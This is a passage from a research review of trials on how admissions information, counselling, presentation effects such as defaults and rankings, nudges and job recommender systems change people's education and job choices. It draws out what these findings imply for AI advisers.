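
The version that suggested fields of study made no detectable difference, but it was a weak test of recommendations. The ministry did not let the site name particular programmes, because it did not want to favour any university. Two of the four suggested fields were also just the most prominent ones in the applicant's own list.

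The trial also provides some evidence on crowding, which worries education experts in China. Applicants who benefited from the scores or the alerts ended up in 910 different programmes, and a fifth of all places in the system went unfilled, so they displaced very few other people. When the researchers simulated giving the alerts to every early applicant, the gains shrank but did not disappear. The result might be worse in a country with fewer spare places, or if an assistant sent everyone to the same few programmes.

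In 2023 the ministry gave a fuller version of the site to everyone who applied early. That left no comparison group, so the researchers sent randomly chosen applicants a WhatsApp message encouraging them to look at it. The message raised the share who opened the site from 52% to 70%. Assuming that the message affected applications only by getting people to open the site, the researchers could estimate the site's effect on applicants who opened it because of the message.

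The estimates are much larger than in 2022. Opening the site made these applicants 12 percentage points more likely to change their lists, against a baseline of 23% among people who did not get the message. Those whose original list would have left them without a place became 3.5 points more likely to get one, against a baseline of 6%. The confidence interval for that second estimate is wide, roughly 0.5 to 6.4 points.

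The site may well have mattered more that year because Chile had just changed its scoring scale, which made old cutoffs useless as a guide. The new site also had a search tool that showed a provisional cutoff for every programme, based on the applications received so far. But the message may also have reminded students to return to their applications, whatever the site contained. In that case, the estimates overstate the website's effect.

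One author, Neilson, founded and runs a company that has contracts with the ministry for work on school assignment, and two others had helped design the university assignment process. The paper discloses both facts and reports what went wrong. The researchers had wanted to show a forecast range for each cutoff, but the ministry dropped this because others involved in admissions opposed it. Applicants therefore saw a single figure that later applications could still change. Universities had to answer questions about these figures without knowing how they were calculated.

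Naviance, a college-planning website that many American high schools buy, plots the grades and test scores of earlier applicants from the same school and marks which of them got in. It is set to show a chart for a college only when enough students from the school have applied there before. *Changing College Choices with Personalized Admissions Information at Scale* (Mulhern, 2021) compared colleges just above and just below that threshold, rather than running a randomised trial. Students shifted their applications towards colleges with a visible chart, especially when it suggested that they had a good chance of admission, and disadvantaged students responded most.

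The charts also discouraged some students from applying to selective colleges. Naviance steered people even though it recommended nothing and its data came from real applicants. Which colleges gained depended partly on a threshold that most users probably didn't know about.

### Information that changed little

For *Expanding College Opportunities for High-Achieving, Low Income Students*, Hoxby and Turner (2013) mailed packs to American students with excellent test scores and low family incomes. The packs explained how to apply to selective colleges and what these would cost after financial aid. They were partly tailored to each student, included application fee waivers that required no paperwork, and cost about $6 per student. Recipients applied to more colleges, got into more of them and enrolled at stronger ones.

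The College Board, which runs the SAT admissions test, later tried a similar national campaign. Gurantz, Howell and colleagues (2021) evaluated it in *A National-Level Informational Experiment to Promote Enrollment in Selective Colleges*, a randomised trial with about 785,000 students. They found no change in where students enrolled, apart from a rise of 0.02 standard deviations in college quality among Black and Hispanic students. The trial was large enough to detect even a modest effect.

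Nobody knows for certain why the two results differ. The later campaign included students from the top half of the test-score distribution, while Hoxby and Turner had concentrated on the top tenth, where the gap between the colleges poor students could attend and the ones they did attend was unusually wide. Larroucau and colleagues suggest that mailings of this kind often fail because they are too general, which is plausible but is an explanation after the fact. The larger trial probably deserves more weight in predicting what a national advice tool will do.

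In Finland, Kerr, Pekkarinen and colleagues (2015) gave students at 97 randomly chosen high schools information about the job prospects for different degrees. About a third of the students said the information changed their beliefs, but on average their applications and enrolment did not change. Hastings and colleagues point out that college in Finland is practically free and that institutions agree the number of places with regulators. Finland therefore lacks the unselective courses leading to low-paying jobs that some Chilean students abandoned once they saw the figures, so Finnish students had less to gain from changing their plans.

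*The Role of Application Assistance and Information in College Decisions* (Bettinger, Long and colleagues, 2012) came closer to isolating the effect of information alone. It studied low-income families who were having their taxes done at H&R Block, an American tax-preparation company. One group got an estimate of the financial aid they could claim, plus immediate help filling in the application. Another group got the estimate but no help. Among high school seniors whose parents received the help, the share who completed two years of college rose from 28% to 36%. The families who got only the estimate did no better than those who got neither. They had personal figures from a professional who had just looked at their finances, but they still had to complete the form without help.

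A recent trial in Chile, reported in *Brief yet Effective* (Barrios-Fernández, Eluchans-Errázuriz and Ramírez-Espinoza, 2026), had a similar result. It involved 26,853 final-year students at 229 vocational schools. Many wanted to go on to higher education, and most came from families poor enough to qualify for free tuition. Yet in a survey before the trial, only 3% correctly identified all the conditions for free tuition. If wrong beliefs were the main obstacle, correcting them should have made a big difference here.

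At some of the schools, every final-year student was due to receive a pack with a calendar of deadlines, a guide to applying and a letter about the fields that former pupils of their school most often chose. The pack cost $2.27 per student. It raised students' knowledge of financial aid by 0.09 standard deviations, but did not make them more confident in what they knew or noticeably change how many enrolled. Fewer than half of the students surveyed at these schools remembered seeing the leaflet, so the result is better evidence about the effect of handing out leaflets than about what would have happened if the students had really learned the rules.

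### What people add

In another arm of the same trial, students got the pack and an invitation to four one-hour sessions with a trained counsellor, in groups of four. The sessions used the information in the pack and on the websites it mentioned, but students could also ask questions, set goals and practise with the online tools. Only 22% of the 814 students invited attended all four sessions, but being invited raised enrolment in higher education by 7 percentage points, and most of that gain remained a year later.

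Counselling cost about $96 per student, or roughly $1,400 for each additional person who enrolled. It raised knowledge of financial aid by 0.28 standard deviations, about three times as much as the pack alone, and made students more confident in what they knew. The benefits were largest for students whose parents had little education or had low expectations for them. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues think the counsellors gave these students advice that others get at home.

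Renée (2025), in *The Long-Term Effects of Career Guidance in High School*, used administrative records to follow students from a Canadian trial up to age 29. Researchers had randomly invited high school students to a career guidance programme, offered them extra financial aid if they went to college, or did both. Guidance increased four-year college enrolment, graduation and adult income. Financial aid also increased enrolment but had a significantly smaller effect on income, which suggests that higher enrolment alone does not explain the income gains from guidance.

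Human advice, however, does not always help. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues cite a programme that trained teachers to deliver a college-planning course. It raised enrolment among high achievers but lowered it among low achievers. Human advisers can steer students too, and the comparison with software should include their mistakes.

These trials set a demanding benchmark for AI advice. Four hours with a counsellor raised enrolment by 7 points, while the ministry's website helped perhaps 1 in 80 of the at-risk applicants who opened it in 2022. The two figures measure different things in different groups, so they can't be read as a ratio. Software is cheaper. The Chilean system cost between $20,000 and $50,000 in total to build, and each additional user cost almost nothing. Trials of chatbots are needed to show whether they can supply some of what the counsellors added.

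### Whether students ended up better off

Most of these experiments can show whether students' choices changed, but not whether the changes benefited them. Kerr et al. and Gurantz et al. measured enrolment, and Mulhern measured applications and attendance. Hoxby and Turner followed students into their first year and found that those given information earned grades as good as the comparison group's, despite competing with stronger classmates. Jensen measured years of schooling but not the boys' later earnings.

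Both Chilean studies that corrected beliefs about earnings or admission rely on predicted income. Hastings and colleagues based their predictions on what people from similar backgrounds had earned after taking the same degrees. They checked these predictions against students who had just made or missed an admission cutoff, and the predictions held up well. They also report that low-income students who saw the earnings page were more likely to stay in college for at least four years. For the 2023 rollout of the admissions website, Larroucau and colleagues predict that an applicant whom the message persuaded to open the site would earn about $87 more a year, thirteen years after high school, though this estimate is only marginally significant.

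Of the studies described here, only Renée's follows people's actual incomes well into adulthood. Income is also an incomplete measure, because a student who gives up a course she would have loved for one with better-paid graduates may earn more and still regret it.

### Why some information moved people

Personalisation is the most popular explanation for why some experiments succeeded and others failed, but it does not explain all the results. The alerts in Chile and the charts on Naviance gave students information about their own chances, while many mailings were generic. But the H&R Block families also received personal estimates, which had no effect without help. Jensen's experiment changed how long boys stayed in school by giving them all the same few national averages.

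Timing probably matters, because students can only act on a correction while their choice is still open. Jensen's interviewers spoke to boys just before most of them left school, and the Chilean website appeared days before a deadline. But the packs in Chile's vocational schools failed even though they arrived just before the deadline to register for the admission exam.

The source of the information explains less of the difference in results than one might expect. Students had good reason to trust both Chile's education ministry, which backed the two successful websites there, and the College Board, whose campaign in the United States changed almost nothing.

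The most convincing explanation is how much work people still had to do to act on what they learned. Applicants in Chile could read an alert and edit their list the same day. Hoxby and Turner's students already had fee waivers, and the families H&R Block helped left with their aid applications under way. Jensen's result also fits. The boys did not have to win a place or complete a complicated form to stay in school, and those whose families could least afford it did not respond.

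Even this explanation rests mainly on comparisons between studies that differed in many ways. Only Bettinger and colleagues and Barrios-Fernández and colleagues randomly varied the help while giving both groups much the same information, and in both studies the help made the difference. If that holds for AI, an assistant built into an application form is likely to steer students more than one that gives the same answers in a separate window.

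## Experiments that changed only the presentation of options

An AI assistant inside an application form can give a student the same facts as one in a separate window. If she applies for different courses depending on which one she uses, the facts don't explain the difference. Economists have found such effects in loan letters, college rankings and the terms of an admissions test, and other researchers have run hundreds of trials of nudges outside education. These results matter for AI advice because an assistant has to present its options in some way.

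### How the same facts lead to different choices

| Mechanism | Why it can change a choice | Example in a guidance system |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The option takes effect unless the person acts | A shortlist that the system has already filled in |
| Order | People look at the top of a list first and may stop there | The first course named in an answer |
| Salience | People give more weight to what stands out | Graduate pay in large type beside each degree |
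| Effort | An option that takes less work is more attractive | A button that adds one course to an application, when other courses need a search |
| Implied endorsement | People treat the arrangement itself as advice | Five suggestions, which a student takes as the right number of applications |

The student in the earlier example left a safer programme off her list because adding it was worth 6 points to her but took 10 points of effort. If an assistant puts that programme on a draft list for her, she keeps it because keeping it takes no effort, although she has learned nothing new about the programme or her chances. A default can also leave her worse off. If another programme on the draft is worth minus 1 point to her, perhaps because of its application fee, and deleting it would take 2 points of effort, she keeps that one too.

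The order of options matters when looking at them takes time. Suppose a student reads down a list of 20 degrees and stops at the first one she would be happy with. Only the degrees in positions 3 and 15 would satisfy her, so she applies for the one in position 3. If the designer had reversed the list, she would have applied for the other. Order would make no difference to someone who read all 20 and compared them.

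With implied endorsement, the student infers that the first course is the most suitable because she assumes an adviser would name the best one first. Picking that course is sensible if her assumption is true. A college that paid for the top position would be taking advantage of the same assumption.

Most real changes in presentation involve several mechanisms at once. The course an assistant lists first is also easy to notice and appears to be recommended. An experiment can therefore show that presentation affected choices without showing why.

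### Three free score reports or four

Until the autumn of 1997, American students who took the ACT, a college admissions test, could send their scores to three colleges free and paid $6 for each additional report. After that, they could send four free. The test's administrator did not publicise the change, and the registration form had room for six colleges both before and after.

Pallais (2013), in *Small Differences that Matter*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people and not others without a researcher arranging it. Among students who sent any scores, 82% of those finishing high school in 1996 sent exactly three reports and 3% sent four. In the class of 2000, 10% sent three and 74% sent four. Students who took the rival SAT could send four reports free all along, and their behaviour changed little, so a general change in habits is an unlikely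 explanation.

Low-income students sent about 0.8 more score reports on average but only 0.08 to 0.14 more applications, depending on whether Pallais compared them only with earlier ACT-takers or also with SAT-takers. Still, they attended colleges whose entrants had scored roughly a quarter of a point higher on the ACT, which is scored out of 36. Students from better-off families also sent more applications but did not attend more selective colleges.

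Pallais calculates that an extra report raised a low-income student's expected lifetime earnings by about $10,900. That figure relies on other researchers' estimates of how much a selective college adds to earnings, because the data did not include these students' later earnings.

The fourth report also became $6 cheaper, so this was not purely a change in presentation. But Pallais doubts that the money explains much. When colleges raised or lowered their application fees, the number of applications they received did not change correspondingly. A price of zero may have a special appeal, but better-off students sent more applications even though they often had to pay a fee for each extra one.

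Pallais favours the explanation that students did not know how many colleges to apply to and took the number of free reports as a hint. Official advice at the time of the paper was to apply to five to eight, more than most students did. The explanation fits the data well, but it remains a conjecture because Pallais had no record of what students believed.

If it is correct, tens of thousands of students followed advice that nobody meant to give. An assistant that lists five courses because five fit on a phone screen could likewise lead students to treat five as a rule of thumb.

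### Loan letters that showed zero

*Student Loan Nudges* (Marx and Turner, 2018) provides cleaner evidence from a randomised trial at a large American community college, a college that offers two-year degrees and admits almost anyone. In the 2015–16 academic year, the college sent 19,724 financial aid applicants an electronic letter listing their aid. For a randomly chosen half, the letter was meant to list a federal loan of $3,500, or $4,500 for students further on in their studies. Eligible students in the other half saw a loan of $0 or no mention of a loan.

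The amount in the letter did not affect how much a student could borrow. Anyone eligible could use the same online form to request a loan of any amount up to the federal limit. A student who did nothing got no loan, whichever letter she had received.

In the comparison group, 23% of students borrowed. Assigning students to get a letter with a loan offer raised that share by 7.3 percentage points (the intention-to-treat effect). Some of the assigned students never received an offer, mostly because they had not enrolled in enough courses when the college prepared their letter. Assignment raised the share who received an offer by 81 points, so the offer itself raised borrowing by 7.3 divided by 0.81, or 9 points.

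Inertia cannot explain the difference, because not borrowing was the default in both groups. The figure in the letter can explain only part of it, because students who borrowed simply because that figure caught their eye would have chosen that exact amount. The offer raised the share of students borrowing exactly the listed amount by 2 percentage points. The other 7 points came from students who borrowed different amounts, some of them quite small.

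Marx and Turner conclude that at least 78% of the effect came from students realising that they could borrow at all, even though every student had received an email explaining how to request a loan. A letter showing $0 was accurate, because a student who took no action would borrow nothing, but many students seem to have read it as a refusal. Someone checking an AI adviser only for false statements would miss a problem like this.

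Students who borrowed because of the offer took out about $4,000 each. Over the year they earned 3.7 more credits than they otherwise would have, and their grade average rose by about 0.6 points on a four-point scale. In the following year they were 11 percentage points more likely to transfer to a public four-year college. The trial found no significant increase in completed degrees, and it was too short to show whether the borrowers could repay.

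Colleges had their own reason to prefer the $0 letter, because the American government can withdraw federal aid from a college whose former students default too often. More than five million students attended colleges whose letters did not offer loans. A system that only provides information can likewise reflect the interests of the organisation that runs it, even when all its figures are correct.

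There are two reasons for caution. The letter was not quite the only thing that varied, because one group's email included a notice about loan limits and the other's included a reminder to borrow wisely. Marx and Turner also ran the experiment at a second community college and found a small effect that could have been due to chance. That college used paper letters, sent them only after students had enrolled, and required more paperwork from borrowers. It also had far fewer participants and a much lower initial borrowing rate, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

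### Ranked lists and alphabetical lists

Most guidance systems produce lists, and the best evidence on lists of colleges comes from the annual ranking in the American magazine US News & World Report. A college's rank usually reflects its quality, so a simple comparison cannot show whether students respond to the rank or to the college. Luca and Smith (2013), in *Salience in Quality Disclosure*, addressed this problem by using natural experiments in which changes to the magazine's formula could move a college up or down without any change in the college itself.

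When US News printed explicit ranks, moving up one place brought a college about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had the quality data and the method to work out the ranks themselves with some effort.

This is close to the imagined trial of alphabetical and ranked lists, except that the magazine did not choose at random how to list each college. So other differences between the two sets of listings could explain part of the contrast.

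Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutional Quality*, found that a page break in a college ranking may affect applications. In the magazine's printed guides from 2004 to 2013, the first page of each ranking ended at or just before rank 50. Applications fell by 2% to 6% when a college slipped past that point, although the overall scores the magazine gave colleges, out of 100, showed no sudden drop there.

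The effect of the page break is hard to separate from the appeal of a round number, because colleges like to advertise being in the top 50. Meyer and colleagues found a larger drop in the earlier years, when more people used the printed guide, which is some evidence for the page break. But they also found weaker signs of a drop at rank 100, which suggests that round numbers matter too.

Researchers disagree about how closely students follow exact ranks. Alter and Reback found that colleges entering the top 25 received 6% to 10% more applications, while a college's exact position made no clear difference, according to *Study* (2014), an announcement from the American Educational Research Association. This fits the page-break finding better than Luca and Smith's steady gain of 1% per place. All three studies still suggest that applicants rely on whatever is most visible. An AI assistant creates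 a similar cutoff whenever it names a few programmes and leaves the rest for a follow-up question.

In these education cases, presentation affected two serious decisions, borrowing thousands of dollars and choosing where to apply. This also weakens the objection that students think too hard about their degrees for presentation to matter.

### Hundreds of trials and two very different averages

Researchers may have heard of the three main cases partly because they are striking. A fairer estimate of how much presentation usually matters would also include less striking results.

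*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) was probably the largest meta-analysis of nudge experiments at the time. It combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average standardised effect of 0.43. In the earlier example of school leavers applying for engineering, an effect of that size would raise the share from 40% to roughly 61%.

An average of published results can be far too high because of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive findings and leave out the rest. Suppose a reworded message raises the share of people who apply from 20% to 22%, and 100 teams each send it to 500 people and the old message to another 500. By chance, their results will typically fall 2 or 3 points above or below the true difference of 2 points. With samples of this size, a difference must be about 5 points to be statistically significant. About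 12 of the 100 teams will get one that large, and if only those results are published, the published average will be a little over 6 points.

If journals print only those 12 results, anyone who pools them will conclude that the message is three times as effective as it is, even though no team has made anything up. Larger samples would mostly solve the problem. With 50,000 people in each group, almost every team would find a significant effect close to 2 points, so it would matter much less which results journals printed.

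Mertens et al. found moderate publication bias in their own data. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same studies in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, using statistical models that estimate the missing results, and judged the bias severe. Their corrected average effect was about 0.04, according to Replication Index's review of the dispute, *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). In the engineering example, that would be 2 percentage points instead of 21.

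The correction relies on assumptions because nobody can observe the missing studies. The paper's conclusion is also narrower than its title suggests. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Maier and colleagues found that effects varied in almost every area they examined, so some nudges might work even where the average effect was near zero.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging the studies at all, on the grounds that an average has little meaning when it combines studies of quite different things, some of which do not properly test a nudge. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that variation between studies was an important issue. Both criticisms apply to an AI adviser, so neither an average of 0.43 nor one of 0.04 would be good evidence of how powerful or harmless it is.

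### Trials by government teams

A better solution to publication bias is to study a complete set of trials. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained all 126 trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that help public agencies apply behavioural research. The trials involved 23 million people. The paper compares them with a sample of nudge trials from academic journals.

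The average nudge raised the share of people who took the intended action by 8.7 percentage points in trials published in academic journals, compared with 1.4 points in trials run by nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences in the nudges.

The 8.7-point figure is also fragile, as *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a later post on Data Colada, shows that leaving out a single paper lowers it to 6.4. The 1.4-point figure is a more believable guide to what an ordinary message from a public body achieves, and it is the best support so far for the premise that freedom to refuse keeps influence small.

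The nudge units mostly changed communications, for example by rewording letters or sending reminders, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded changes to defaults. Their average therefore cannot be used to predict what would happen if a system filled in a student's shortlist for her.

In the United States, students must complete a long form, the FAFSA, to get federal financial aid, and many who would qualify never do. Earlier local projects had used reminders and encouragement to get more students to complete it. Bird, Castleman and colleagues (2021), in *Nudging at scale*, tested whether this would work across a whole state and nationally. They ran two randomised trials that reached more than 800,000 students, working with a state system and with the Common Application, a website for applying to many American colleges.

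The messages made no difference to how many students received aid or enrolled in college, overall or in any group the researchers examined. The researchers varied the wording, timing and means of delivery, but no version worked. In the national trial, according to J-PAL, some messages stressed the benefits of applying, others said that applying was normal, and others encouraged students to make a plan. Students received them by post, email or text.

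Rosinger, one of the researchers, told Inside Higher Ed that messages for a whole country had to be more generic, and that students felt less connected to the Common Application than to a local sender. If generic messages were the problem, an AI assistant would have an advantage, since it can adapt its answer to each student. But Bird and colleagues found no evidence that offering some students in the trial one-to-one advice helped either. An optional service may do little if few people use it, so the result does not rule out an effect among students who talk to an adviser.

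The loan letters reached students while they were reviewing their aid and led directly to a short request form, whereas FAFSA reminders still left students with a long form to fill in. Marx and Turner suggest that small changes can matter a great deal at the moment students make a decision. This fits the evidence from the information trials, where people were more likely to act if little work remained.

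### Newer pooled estimates

Pooled research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly supported the lower estimates. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* combined 838 average effects from 269 earlier meta-analyses, covering 6,327 randomised trials in health, finance and sustainability. The average effect was 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after it, which is small but clearly above zero. The analysis covers behaviour change in general, including programmes that require much more of people than a nudge does.

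The blog post *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes another synthesis, which combined 14 meta-analyses of nudges covering more than 1,600 original studies and about 30 million participants. It found a small positive effect that became statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction.

In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 studies of attempts to encourage greener behaviour without paying people. They reached a similar conclusion to Maier and colleagues in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. The two reanalyses are not entirely independent, because Bartoš worked on both and the teams used similar methods. The studies came from a collection published in 2019, so the experiments date from then or earlier.

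These averages do not give a single number that applies to a new system, because they cover different behaviours and depend on how each team corrects for unpublished results. They do make it unlikely that a typical change in wording has the effect of 0.43 that Mertens et al. reported.

### Why an average is a poor forecast for an AI adviser

The spread around an average can matter more than the average itself. In the analysis of 269 meta-analyses, the corrected mean was 0.063 and the standard deviation of the underlying effects was about 0.129. If those effects follow a normal distribution, 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean:

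0.063 ± 1.96 × 0.129 = −0.19 to 0.32

In the engineering example, that range runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 15. Roughly three in ten effects would be below zero, meaning the intervention pushed people the wrong way. Each of the 838 effects was an average of several trials, so single interventions probably vary even more. The mean alone is not enough to predict whether a particular guidance tool would do almost nothing, work well or backfire.

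Some of this variation comes from the type of nudge. A pre-filled list changes what happens if a student does nothing, whereas a reworded reminder still requires her to act. Some also comes from the setting. Marx and Turner tested much the same idea at two community colleges and found a clear effect at only one. At that college, the offer raised borrowing by 12 points among students who already had student debt, but by 6 points among those who had none.

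Most nudge trials also measure the difference between two presentations, not the total influence of either. If researchers send an old letter to half of a group and a new one to the other half, and both halves respond the same way, the letters may both be useless or both be very persuasive. Similarly, an assistant might strongly affect where students apply whether it lists courses by salary or by distance, but a trial that compared two wordings of the same salary list would not measure either effect.

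Repeated use makes forecasting harder still, because a typical trial tests one message, while a student might consult an assistant every week for months. Suppose each of five conversations changes the choices of 1.4% of users. The total is 1.4% if the same people respond each time and 7% if different people do. It could be below 1.4% if later conversations undo the effects of earlier ones. We cannot determine from single-message trials which of these is closest to the truth.

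The effects of a nudge may also fade before the student has to decide. *How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) pooled studies of environmental nudges and found significant effects for up to 60 days, with much more variable results after that. An assistant could renew its influence whenever the student came back. Unlike a letter, it can also learn what she cares about and adapt its arguments.

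Other reasons suggest a smaller influence. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines why nudges often have less effect when organisations use them more widely, and considers how motivated people already were and whether the nudge only shifts them from one option to another. A student who uses an assistant to look for engineering courses might have applied for one anyway. A prompt that fills places on one course may mainly draw applicants from a similar course nearby, in which case the number of engineers stays about the same.

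People who consult an assistant have also asked for advice, unlike most people who receive a letter from a public agency. Having asked could make them more willing to follow the assistant's suggestions, or better prepared to question them. To find out, researchers have to test the systems themselves with real users and record what those users later choose.

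## Trials of systems that recommend jobs

Most of the large trials of this kind tested job recommenders. Public employment services, the agencies that help unemployed people find work, hosted many of these trials. They run large job boards and can often link a person's activity there to official records of who later employed them, so researchers can track whether a suggestion leads to a job.

### How a recommender puts jobs in order

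A job recommender uses data about job seekers, such as their past occupations, skills and clicks, and data about vacancies, such as pay, location and requirements. A model uses these data to score each pairing of a person and a vacancy. The system then shows each person the few vacancies that scored highest for them.

The operator chooses what the score should measure. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the job board Indeed predicts clicks and applications, while most of the systems that economists have tested with public employment services predict hiring. France's public employment service scores vacancies without predicting anything. It compares each vacancy with what the job seeker has asked for and gives every criterion a fixed weight. Occupation and skills together account for about two-thirds of the score, and pay for less than 7%.

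Suppose a job seeker would accept any job that pays at least €1,800 a month, and the system has to rank four vacancies for her. For each vacancy in the table, her expected gain from applying is her chance of being hired multiplied by the monthly pay above €1,800.

| Vacancy | Chance that she clicks | Chance of being hired if she applies | Monthly pay | Expected gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
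| Museum assistant | 30% | 1% | €2,000 | €2 |
| Warehouse worker | 8% | 10% | €1,900 | €10 |
| Site manager | 12% | 2% | €3,200 | €28 |
| Care coordinator | 15% | 6% | €2,500 | €42 |

Ranking by predicted clicks puts the museum job first, ranking by the jobseeker's chance of being hired puts the warehouse job first, and ranking by pay puts the site manager's job first. The care coordinator's job is the best one for her to apply for, but it comes second in all three rankings. If the system shows her only the top vacancy, she will not see that job, even though every figure behind the ranking is correct.

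Bied and colleagues make this argument with a fuller model that also includes the burden of applying and the discouragement of being rejected. They also show that the choice of objective matters in practice. For the average French job seeker in their data, the vacancy with the best hiring score ranked 2,027th on her own stated criteria, and the vacancy that best met her criteria ranked 4,403rd by hiring score.

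They then ran two experiments with the French service, showing lists from different algorithms to 18,947 job seekers in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. People responded better to lists that combined their preferences with their hiring prospects than to lists based on only one. In the second experiment, an algorithm that predicted applications did nearly as well as one designed to approximate the best ranking for job seekers. This is fairly good news for commercial job boards, many of which already predict applications. But the model assumes that people know their chances when they decide whether to apply, and another French trial gives reason to doubt that. Everyone in these experiments received a list, so the results compare algorithms but don't measure the effect of receiving a list.

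Developers usually judge a recommender by how well it predicts. *Designing labor market recommender systems*, a paper about a French system, reports that in 57% of cases the job a person eventually got was among the system's first 100 suggestions. This measures the system's accuracy but not how far it steered people, since they may have found those jobs without its help. A system that predicted clicks perfectly might steer people very little, because it would mostly show them jobs they would have opened anyway.

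### Suggesting other occupations

Some systems suggest whole occupations and leave the job seeker to find a vacancy. In an early trial, Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, invited people to a computer room once a week for twelve weeks to search for real jobs. There were 300 participants, according to an earlier version of the paper. After three weeks, the researchers changed the search page for half of them to show occupations related to the one each person was looking for, along with vacancies in those occupations.

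Microeconomic Insights' *Providing low-cost labor market information to assist jobseekers* explains that the suggestions came from records of which occupations people had moved between and from an American database of occupations that require similar skills. Participants who saw them considered a wider range of jobs and got more interviews. What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on economic policy, adds that the effects were stronger among people who had searched narrowly and been out of work for more than two and a half months. The estimated effect on finding a job was slightly negative, but the sample was too small to conclude much from this.

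*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a similar idea on almost everyone receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark. From March 2019, the researchers randomly varied what 92,098 people saw on their personal page of the official job site. Benefit recipients had to log in at least weekly, so the trial did not depend on people seeking out a new tool.

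One group saw up to three alternative occupations, which the researchers chose based on the jobs that unemployed people from the same occupation had recently found. A second group saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already listed. A third group saw both, and the comparison group saw only general information about the site.

Showing people alternative occupations raised the share of applications they sent to such occupations over the next four weeks by 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5% in the comparison group. It lowered the share they sent to the occupations they had originally listed by 0.9 points, from about 53%. Showing the vacancy count raised that share by 0.8 points. Altmann and colleagues think many people took the count as good news about their usual line of work. Among those who saw both messages, neither shift was clearly detectable.

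Like Naviance's charts, the vacancy count steered people without recommending anything. Its effect was about as large as that of the explicit suggestions, so a rule that covered recommendations but exempted plain facts would have missed half of the steering in this trial.

### Suggesting particular jobs and employers

The largest of these trials took place on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which lists almost every vacancy in the country. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) built a recommender that learned only from clicks, as they describe in *How can AI improve search and matching*. If two people had opened many of the same adverts, it suggested to each person jobs the other had viewed. It produced new lists every day from the previous 30 days of clicks.

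Between April 2021 and March 2022, a random half of 1.9 million users saw up to ten suggested vacancies under the heading "Suggestions for you". The suggestions appeared at the bottom of the page, with only four visible at first. The researchers also randomised 605,000 vacancies, so that the system could recommend only half of them.

The suggestions raised clicks on recommended jobs by 44%. Those jobs received only about 3% of clicks in the comparison group, so the increase equals a little over 1% of all clicks. Users also clicked less on other jobs. Applications to recommended jobs rose by 31%, but the total number of applications did not change significantly. Among registered job seekers, the share who later had any earnings rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 60.5%.

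A few links at the bottom of a page put four more people in work for every thousand, which is a small but real benefit. The recommendations also affected where people worked about twice as much among the young, the unemployed and those with little education as they did on average. These users had the most to gain from good recommendations, and bad ones would probably harm them more than others.

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of recommendations sent by email rather than listed on a job board. In late 2019 the researchers sent more than 2.4 million emails to about 534,000 French job seekers and none to another 267,000. Each email named one or two employers that an official website, La Bonne Boîte, predicted would hire soon, even if they had not advertised a job, and said they were likely to be interested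 in the reader's profile.

About 64% of the recipients opened an email and 25% clicked on a link. In a survey, they reported applying to about 7% of the employers the emails had named, but Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6% anyway. Over four months, 19% of the comparison group found work, and the emails did not significantly change that share. With 800,000 people in the trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is narrow, from about −0.1 to 0.3 percentage points, so a large effect is very unlikely. Short-term contracts may have risen by 0.14 points, but the evidence is weak.

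In the same trial, applications to employers with above-median predicted hiring were more than three times as likely to succeed as applications to employers below the median. Yet job seekers applied to both groups at similar rates, which suggests that they did not know how much their chances differed.

Bob Emploi, a French website run by a non-profit organisation, gave broader advice. It had no job listings and combined personalised suggestions about where to search with general advice on how to search, according to a VoxEU column by the researchers who evaluated it. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2022) followed job seekers for 18 months after encouraging some of them to use the site. They found no effect on the time people spent searching, the range of occupations or places they considered, or whether they found work. *Can a Digital Job Search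 Coach Reduce Unemployment*, another version of the study, reports 212,277 participants, 56% of whom received the encouragement.

These results cover everyone who received the encouragement, including people who ignored it. Bob Emploi's users also had to look elsewhere for a vacancy after getting its advice, whereas Platsbanken's users were one click from an advert. The education trials showed a similar pattern, in which information had more effect when people could act on it immediately. But the two systems also differed in content, country and method of evaluation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

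A later trial by Belot and colleagues, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2025, again tested suggesting occupations to job seekers. Altmann and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that the suggestions made long-term unemployed people more likely to find stable jobs. Advice may therefore help people who have run out of ideas even where it does little for the average job seeker.

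### From a click to a job

The table shows the average effects before accounting for competition between people who received advice. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Trial | Clicks | Breadth of search | Applications | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belot and colleagues, 2019 | – | Wider | More interviews | No significant change |
| Altmann and colleagues, suggested occupations | – | Share to original occupations: −0.9 pp | Share to suggested occupations: +0.6 pp | No significant change in finding a job |
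| Le Barbanchon and colleagues | +44% on recommended jobs, +0.4% in total | – | +31% to recommended jobs, no significant change in total | +0.4 pp |
| Behaghel and colleagues | 25% of recipients clicked | – | About +1 pp for each recommended employer | No significant change overall |
| Ben Dhia and colleagues | – | No change | – | No change |

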